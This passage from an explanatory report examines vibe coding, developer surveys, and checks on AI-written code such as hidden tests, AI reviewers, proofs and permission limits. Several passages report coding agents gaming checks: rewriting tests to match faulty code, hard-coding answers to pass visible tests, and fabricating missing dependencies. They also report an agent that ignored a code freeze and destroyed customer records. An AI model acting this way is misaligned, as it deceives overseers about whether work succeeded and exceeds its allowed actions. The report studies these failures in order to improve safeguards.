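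The developers kept control partly by asking for little at a time. Two had plans with 70 or more steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median across all 13 developers was 1.8 steps per prompt.

Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers, who said they had to modify an agent's code about half the time. Twenty-three considered agents unsuitable for producing code in one go without changes or checks, and five thought they were suitable. The researchers invited 4,141 people through AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% responded, so the sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts.

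The paper's title is too sweeping for a study of 13 people, three of whom may not have read the code. All three were working on unfamiliar tasks, where they were probably least able to spot a mistake by reading. A person's ability to read code therefore depends partly on the task.

The audience may also explain part of the contrast with Chou and colleagues' videos, since people have a reason to read less code than usual when streaming a vibe coding session and more when sharing a screen with a university researcher. Both studies date from 2025, and Willison has since admitted to reviewing less of his agents' code as the agents improved.

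### What large surveys asked

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of developers each year. The table combines its 2025 results with two surveys from 2026, one from April and one from the summer. traeai reposted the chart from the April survey. Our World in Data gives the wording of the summer survey's question, and the result comes from TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*.

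| Survey | Question | Share who use them |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" | 79%, including 47% daily |
| April 2026 | "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" | 59%, including 37% daily |
| Summer 2026 | "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?" | 83% |

Agent use has grown quickly. When Stack Overflow asked the April question in 2025, only 31% said they used agents. The first and third questions differ too much to show whether overall AI use rose by four points.

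None of these questions distinguishes vibe coding from AI-assisted programming. Stack Overflow asked about vibe coding in 2025, and The Decoder reports that 12% of respondents said they practised it, 72% said they didn't and another 5% firmly rejected it. If the term is used broadly, the share who vibe code could be as high as 79%. Even the respondents in the 12% may be doing different things, since Siddeeq and colleagues found six conceptions of vibe coding in 239 sources.

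Answers about trust depend just as much on the question. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that in Stack Overflow's summer survey, nearly half of developers said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions. Temporal (2026) reports that 85.5% of more than 550 engineers trust agents' output "at least somewhat". A cautious developer could give all three answers. Temporal sells infrastructure for running agents, so it benefits if companies feel confident about them.

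JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Of these, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily (ITmedia, *「毎日使う68％」*, 2026). In a later report on the survey, 58% of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing AI-written code or other AI output (IT之家, *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, 2026).

Many developers are therefore still reviewing code, but none of these figures measures how much of it they read before release. They may be spending more time on review and still reading a smaller share. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) describes another survey, of 7,258 web developers, in which the reported share of code written by AI doubled from 28% to 56% in a year. If those developers produced as much code as before, they had twice as much AI-written code to read. According to beSpacific's *State of Web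 Dev AI survey* (2026), the organizers warned that a survey about AI probably attracts people who already use it.

Stack Overflow's respondents are also volunteers, and all these surveys rely on what people say about themselves. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged even their own speed, so they may also misjudge how carefully they read code.

### People who don't read code and people who can't

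*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 162 vibe coders, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The survey separated them by programming experience into professional developers, novices and people with no programming training, with a third in each group. All of them first saw the same definition of vibe coding.

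One question was how often respondents checked AI-generated code before using it. About 45% of professionals said always, and about 45% of novices said often. Only people without training answered "never". However, checking doesn't have to mean reading the code. Someone who clicks through every new app before sharing it could honestly answer "always" without having seen any code.

Other answers show more clearly what happens when something goes wrong. People rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the median rating for each group.

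| Statement | No training | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated code looks correct but hides deeper problems" | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| "I usually run the code once to see if it works" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "If an error occurs, I reprompt instead of manually debugging" | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| "Sometimes I give up on debugging because I can't understand the AI's code" | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The groups did not differ significantly on the first two statements. People without training were about as aware as professionals that the code might contain hidden faults, but they were more likely to give up because they couldn't understand it. Fawzy and colleagues call this a possible "perception–action gap". But their questions about faults were general, so the groups may differ in how well they understand particular risks, such as missing access rules.

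Advice to review the code can help only people able to read it. A professional who can read code but skips review may need more time, or a manager who values careful work. Marc Backes, a senior software engineer, said that the race to move faster had made even reading code seem like "the old way", according to Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026). Someone like him could follow the advice if the pressure to move faster eased.

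An online shop owner who has never programmed can't read an access rule, even with plenty of time and encouragement. The owner could run the shop again or ask the model whether the code is safe, but neither is the same as reading the code. Telling the owner to review it may even do harm if customers then assume that somebody has. One non-professional in Chou and colleagues' videos did something better and asked professional developers to look for security problems.

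In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, people who spent more time coding without AI also checked AI-written code more often. Once the researchers accounted for this and for experience with vibe coding, the label "professional" no longer made a significant difference. That fits the idea that practice matters more than job title, but the survey can't show that practice causes people to check more, since careful people may prefer to write more of their own code.

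### Losing track of one's own program

A builder who stops reading code may lose track of what the program contains. In Chou and colleagues' videos, the person who never opened a file had to ask the model for the address of the app's administration page. A professional who had lost track of the model's output asked it, "Where are we with this?"

Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, describe the consequences in one of their own projects, a tool for analysing code. It was soon ready to demonstrate, but then the results stopped displaying correctly. Each time they asked the assistant for a fix, it added hundreds of lines, including new error handling and debugging panels, but the fault remained. They eventually read the code and found a simple mismatch between the user interface and the server code. A team that couldn't read code would have had to keep asking for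 fixes, while each attempt made the program harder to understand.

This is a single project, described by the people who built it. The JetBrains survey covers far more developers but measures something vaguer. 46% said they felt less ownership of their code, and 55% said AI had made them more creative. Neither figure measures whether developers understand their code, since someone can feel little ownership of code they understand, or feel proud of a program without knowing how it works.

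Surveys also can't show whether developers lose skill. In a JetBrains survey, 59% of developers who regularly used AI said they learned new technologies faster. They may be right, since a model can explain unfamiliar code on request. But someone who finishes a first project sooner in a new language may feel that they have learned the language even if the model wrote most of the code. Researchers would have to test what developers can do without the model and ask them to explain how code they released a month earlier works.

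### Software people could not have made before

In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, people without training agreed most strongly that vibe coding "lets me build software I could not have built otherwise". Their median answer was 5, compared with 4 for novices and 3 for professionals. Among those without training, 46% never coded any other way.

Some experienced programmers also say AI lets them do work they otherwise could not. One of Huang and colleagues' respondents, who had worked in software for more than 25 years and was on disability, wrote that agents had made it possible to code again. Willison told *Business Insider* that AI had made his work much more fulfilling, because he could finish projects alone that would once have needed a small team.

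A survey of people who still vibe code probably overstates the typical benefit, since it leaves out those who tried and gave up. Even so, these benefits are a good reason not to tell everyone who can't read code to stop making software. Among people without training, 65% used vibe coding for hobbies or creative projects and 56% for other personal projects, where a fault may harm only the builder. But nine of the 54 (about 17%) said they used it for production work in their jobs, so their colleagues and customers may depend on software that its maker couldn't read.

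## Experiments on checks that could replace or support reading the code

People who can't read code need another way to find out whether their program is safe. Some professional programmers now argue that nobody should have to read code if the tests of what the program does are good enough.

### The compiler argument

A team at StrongDM builds software that manages users' permissions across connected services. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, the company's technology chief, McCarthy (2026), says that people must not write or review the team's code.

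Ordinary tests were not enough because agents took shortcuts, such as making a function always return "true", and could rewrite a test to match faulty code. The team wrote "scenarios", which follow a user through a whole task, and often stored them outside the project. A model estimated what share of the scenario runs would satisfy the user. The team also had agents build imitations of Slack, Jira, Google Docs and other services, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services.

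McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, admires the hidden scenarios but finds the approach far less interesting if it really adds $20,000 a month per engineer. McCarthy gives no figures for how many faults the scenarios miss, so his account doesn't show how well the method works.

Supporters often compare coding agents to compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions that programmers rarely inspect. *Read the code* (Reece, 2026) quotes the developer Steve Troughton-Smith, who expects manual review of AI-written code to disappear too because "these agents are the new compilers". *Coding agents as the new compilers* (2026) makes the same comparison but attaches conditions, including clear specifications, enforced tests and a named person responsible for testing the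 result.

Reece, who reads everything AI writes for him, replies that a compiler is predictable and never makes decisions about an app's design. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) adds that a compiler has to preserve the meaning of the code it translates. The security company asked three leading models to translate a C function, which adds one to a number, into Python. In C, integers have a maximum size, and going past it can have unpredictable results, while Python's integers can keep growing. None of the models pointed out the difference.

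The information missing from a request matters more here than predictability. A model that always wrote the same code for the same request would still have to fill in whatever the request left out. For example, "Let customers see their orders" doesn't specify that strangers must not see them. A compiler doesn't have to fill in that rule, because the source code already determines who can see the orders, even if it does so incorrectly.

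Trail of Bits also describes a crash in its plagiarism detector, Vendetect. Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function and rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the program no longer produced any output. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization. A vibe coder who checked only for the crash might have accepted the rewrite. However, the project's tests failed, so the example supports testing as much as reading the code.

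The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether other checks can catch what a request leaves out. Better tests would not settle the separate question of responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that existing regulation is not prepared for software that no person has written or reviewed.

### Replaying 70 old mistakes

Deng and colleagues tested several low-effort precautions on 70 flaws from their audit of vibe-coded apps. They drew the flaws at random from those for which they still had the earlier version of the app, could reconstruct the task and could clearly judge whether the flaw had returned. The sample covered seven of their eight failure modes. They excluded hallucination because it is hard to reproduce.

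For each flaw, they restored the app to its state before the mistake and asked an agent for the same feature again, without telling it the relevant security rule. In the baseline setting, the agent used GPT-5.6-Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model, with its default harness, and got a short request like one a non-expert would write. Each of the other seven settings changed one thing from the baseline. With three attempts for each of the 70 flaws in each of the eight settings, there were 1,680 runs.

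| Setting | Runs in which the flaw returned, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Request adds "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Harness with added security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
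| Detailed technical request | 96 | 45.7% |

The chance that an agent will write a vulnerable feature could be higher or lower than the baseline figure of 25.7%. All 70 tasks had already gone wrong once, which makes them riskier than average. But Deng and colleagues counted only the return of the same or a similar flaw, so a run that introduced a completely different one counted as a success.

The comparisons between settings are more useful, because every setting faced the same 70 tasks. Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate, and so did the hardened harness's security instructions. Violations of unstated security rules fell from 24.2% of baseline runs to 9.1% with the hardened harness and 6.1% with the production request. The hardened harness made no difference to how often agents forgot obligations, such as adding a password check they had postponed.

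Asking the agent to check its own work lowered the rate by only about two points, which could easily be chance. The middle model did much better than the weakest, but the strongest did no better than the middle one.

The detailed technical request did worst. Deng and colleagues suggest that agents followed it more literally and used less security judgement of their own. The researchers deliberately left the relevant security rule out of every request, and an expert might have included it, so this result doesn't mean that experts get worse code.

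In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned (20.7%), the agent had explicitly identified the risk. It often wrote a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem. Deng and colleagues recommend that the harness prevent the agent from finishing a task while such a risk remains. This safeguard would help users who don't read warnings.

The same request could also produce safe code on one attempt and unsafe code on another. This happened in 22% of the 560 combinations of flaw and setting, each tried three times, so one safe result is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

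Even the best setting leaves a lot of risk in a whole app. If an agent has six independent chances to make a mistake, each with a risk of 11%, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%, compared with about 83% at the baseline rate. Adding a few words to the request is worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but the app still needs other checks. Security reminders also left most of the working code in SusVibes vulnerable.

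### Tests that a program can pass without doing its job

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a team can rely on tests that the agent can see. Its 30 tasks range from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads data files to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a full description and visible tests, which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might sort records into groups, while a hidden test joins two tables, groups the result and filters it.

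The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but with Claude Code the pass rate on the hidden tests was 43–48 percentage points lower. The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs and weaker models, although size was only a rough guide. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Giving agents more rounds to improve their code did not reliably close the gap.

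Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the intended task. Some cases clearly fit, such as a "compiler" that consisted of stored answers to the visible tests. But an agent that tries to make the features work together and fails would also leave a gap, with the same result for the person relying on the tests.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that set up existing software. In one case, the tests passed only because the agent had made its own replacement for a missing component. Telling agents not to do this made it less common but did not stop it.

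These results support StrongDM's decision to hide its scenarios from the agents. Hidden tests are harder to pass by accident or by cheating, and scenarios that combine features resemble real use, but both still cover only what somebody thought to test.

In property-based testing, the tester states a rule, and software checks it on thousands of random inputs. This covers more cases than a test that gives one input and its correct output. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of a sorting function, where the rule is that no item in the result may be larger than the next. For the online shop, the rule could be that no customer can open anyone else's order. Software could then create hundreds of customers and orders and try every combination, without anyone needing to read the code.

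The rule has to be complete, though. A sorting function that always returns an empty list would pass Imperial's example, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The tester must also require the result to contain the same items as the input.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change and comments on it, as a colleague would. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of this approach. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft collected bugs that people had found and fixed, traced each one to the change that introduced it, and had AI agents review that change without telling them it contained a bug. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large company repositories.

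On the open-source tasks, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its five most important comments 71.9% of the time. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. On the company code, which the models could not have seen in training, agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%. This was partly because only 22.8% of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects.

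Bugs were also harder to catch in large changes. When the size of a change rose by one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale, the odds of catching the bug fell by about 41%, which would lower a 72% chance to about 60%. Having an agent review small changes one by one should therefore work better than handing it a finished application, as a vibe coder is likely to do.

Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. Neither figure measures how good people are at reviewing. The researchers built half the benchmark from bugs that reviewers had caught before a change was accepted and half from bugs discovered later. Human reviewers therefore score 100% on one half and zero on the other by definition. The agent caught 64.2% of the later discoveries, so the combined figure is

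(100 + 64.2) / 2 = 82.1%.

The agent did better on the bugs that human reviewers had caught, finding 79.6% of them. Bugs that people miss therefore seem to be harder for agents too, so adding an AI reviewer to a human one helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. Even so, the agent caught nearly two thirds of the bugs that people missed, which is impressive.

In practice, the combination may do worse, because an AI's comments affect where people look. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found extra minor problems but no extra serious ones, and saved no time.

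Older and simpler reviewers did much worse. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 known defects in Python projects, and the best caught about a third. Most of the systems used models such as GPT-5.2 and looked at the change without running any code. The commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist caught only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by how sensible its comments seemed would have trusted it far too much.

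*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) warns that related models may share weaknesses, though its data can't show how often they do. This is another reason for caution when the same model writes and reviews code. Using a model from a different company as the reviewer is an easy precaution, but the similar exam profiles of Qwen and GPT-5.5 suggest that it won't remove the problem.

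### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

Adding more agents can also make checking worse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

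With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The difference was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice the harm and fix it. Single agents' average advantage across the models was 24 points, but it fell to four after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

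Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it.

The experiment covered only Claude models, and missed checks explained less of the gap on the other programming task, a news recommender. Because the goals conflicted, the programs' scores also partly reflect a choice between safety and cost. But the result is relevant to ordinary code, because many security flaws arise between parts that each look fine. In the audit, one agent protected an app's new functions but left 11 old ones open, so a reviewer assigned only to the new functions would have found nothing wrong.

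### What human reviewers catch

*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that early formal inspections found 82% of a product's known defects. This is the best-known figure for human review and one of the oldest. Those inspections followed a rigid process, and review has become much lighter since, so the figure is weak evidence of how many defects a programmer would find by skimming a pull request.

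It is unclear what share of the faults in AI-written code people catch today. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists controlled studies of reviewers' fatigue and overreliance on AI as future work.

*Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites studies of ordinary code review in which reviewers paid less attention to the later parts of a change and reviewed larger changes less effectively. It also cites a finding that 75% of the defects found in review concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. Review can therefore help a team and still miss many security flaws.

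*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one, all from Google's Chromium OS project. Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when the change touched more folders and when they had more reviews to do. The researchers chose how many reviews of each kind to include, so these counts don't measure how often reviewers catch flaws.

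AI makes both problems worse by producing more code and larger changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* looked at open-source projects for AI research and development. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI got a formal review from another person. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but weighting by contributor removes this difference, so a few very active people may account for most of it. The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", whose work showed stronger signs of automation. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines than before on both kinds of pull request.

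Fewer comments could mean better code, but they could also mean that people are reading less carefully, and a formal approval doesn't show which.

### Proof, and what it leaves out

Formal verification can cover every possible input to a program, while testing covers only some. Someone writes an exact statement of what the program must do, and a proof checker confirms each step of a mathematical proof that the code satisfies it. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote the code or the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

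Trail of Bits wants tools that can prove a model's changes preserve a program's intended behaviour. Of all the checks in this section, this comes closest to giving AI-written code the kind of guarantee people expect from a compiler. In late 2025 the company said such methods existed for certain domains but still had to be extended to AI-written code.

However, a proof guarantees only the statement it proves. If the statement for a sorting function requires only that the result be in order, a checker will accept a proof for a function that always returns an empty list. The shop's owner could have a valid proof that the order page shows customers only their own orders, while a forgotten export function sends everyone's orders to anyone who requests them.

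Some requirements are also hard to state. A proof that the Django login check from SusVibes gave the right answers would not have covered how its timing leaked information. Trail of Bits points out that most programming languages give programmers no way to require constant timing, so compilers have not reliably preserved it.

If models become good at writing the proofs, the hard part will be deciding what to prove. The shop owner would still need someone who knows that strangers might ask for other people's orders. Proof makes most sense for small, critical parts with clear rules, such as a permission check that every request must pass.

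### Limits on what an agent can touch

Permission limits reduce the damage a mistake can do, whereas tests, reviews and proofs are meant to find mistakes. Jha and colleagues describe levels of autonomy in which an agent's reach grows from the repository at L2 to the systems customers use at L4.

Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences depend on a model's judgement, for instance to recognize a dangerous instruction. Jason Lemkin's code freeze was such a defence, and Replit's agent ignored it. If the agent had worked on a copy of the database, without the password to the real data, the customer records would have survived even if the agent had misunderstood everything.

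Sensible limits for a coding agent include a separate computer or isolated container to work in, a test database with invented customers, backups it can't delete, and a requirement for approval before it publishes anything. Jha and colleagues still list enforceable limits as an open research problem, so the evidence for them comes more from incidents like Lemkin's than from controlled trials.

Xie built VibeGuard, an automatic gate that inspects a software package just before publication and blocks it if it contains passwords, private files or a source map with the original code. It blocked seven small projects with planted problems and passed one clean project. Xie built all eight for the test, so the perfect score is little evidence of how VibeGuard would perform on real software. Still, a gate like this would probably have stopped the Claude Code leak, whoever or whatever caused it, because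 it checks the files about to be published.

Neither limits nor gates make the application itself secure. An agent that never touches real data can still write a shop application that shows every customer's orders to strangers once the owner puts it online.

### A public shop and a private script

How much checking a program needs depends on what can go wrong. *I still care about the code* (2025), an article on Martin Fowler's website, suggests considering how bad a mistake would be, how likely it is and how likely someone is to notice it. By these measures, a private script needs much less checking than a public online shop.

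Suppose someone asks an agent for a script that renames their holiday photos by date. Only they will use it, it needs no internet connection, and a wrong name is easy to see. The worst plausible outcome is that it overwrites or deletes photos. Running it on a copy of the folder protects the originals, and they can compare the number of files before and after to check for missing photos. Reading the code would add very little, and Fowler recommends vibe coding for this kind of disposable software.

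Suppose the same person wants an online shop that stores names, addresses and orders. Strangers can attack it at any time, customers would bear much of the harm, and a leak may leave no visible sign.

| Check | Photo script | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Say what to rename and forbid deletion | Ask for production-ready code and state who may see what |
| Tests | Try it on a copy and count the files | Test whole purchases, and try to open other customers' orders |
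| AI review | Optional | Review every change, preferably with a different model, then the whole app |
| Human review | Unnecessary | Have a competent person read the login, payment and access rules |
| Proof | Unnecessary | Perhaps for the central permission check |
| Agent's permissions | Only the copied folder | Invented customer data, with no access to the live database |
| Before release | Keep the original photos | Check for exposed secrets, make a backup and name someone to handle problems |

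The human reviewer costs the shop the most. Reading every line may be impractical, but the rules about logins, money and access are usually a small part of the code, and many of the serious flaws the audit found were there. The reviewer also needs to look for functions that bypass those rules. The owner can reduce the work by using established login and payment services instead of having a model write new ones. Trail of Bits similarly recommends that models assemble ready-made, verified parts.

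A rough calculation shows why the expense can be worthwhile. Suppose a $2,000 review would cut the chance of a leak from 30% to 10%, and a leak would do $50,000 of damage. The review would then prevent an expected loss of

(0.30 − 0.10) × $50,000 = $10,000.

If the worst the photo script can do is waste $100 of somebody's time, even a perfect review could not save more than $100. These numbers are invented, and a shop owner will rarely know the real ones. Any estimate of the damage should include the customers' losses as well as the owner's.

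The checks a program needs can change even if its code doesn't. If the owner of the photo script puts it on a website where strangers can upload pictures, the script has to handle malicious files and prevent users from seeing each other's photos. It then needs most of the checks in the shop's column, even if it has worked perfectly on the owner's computer for a year.
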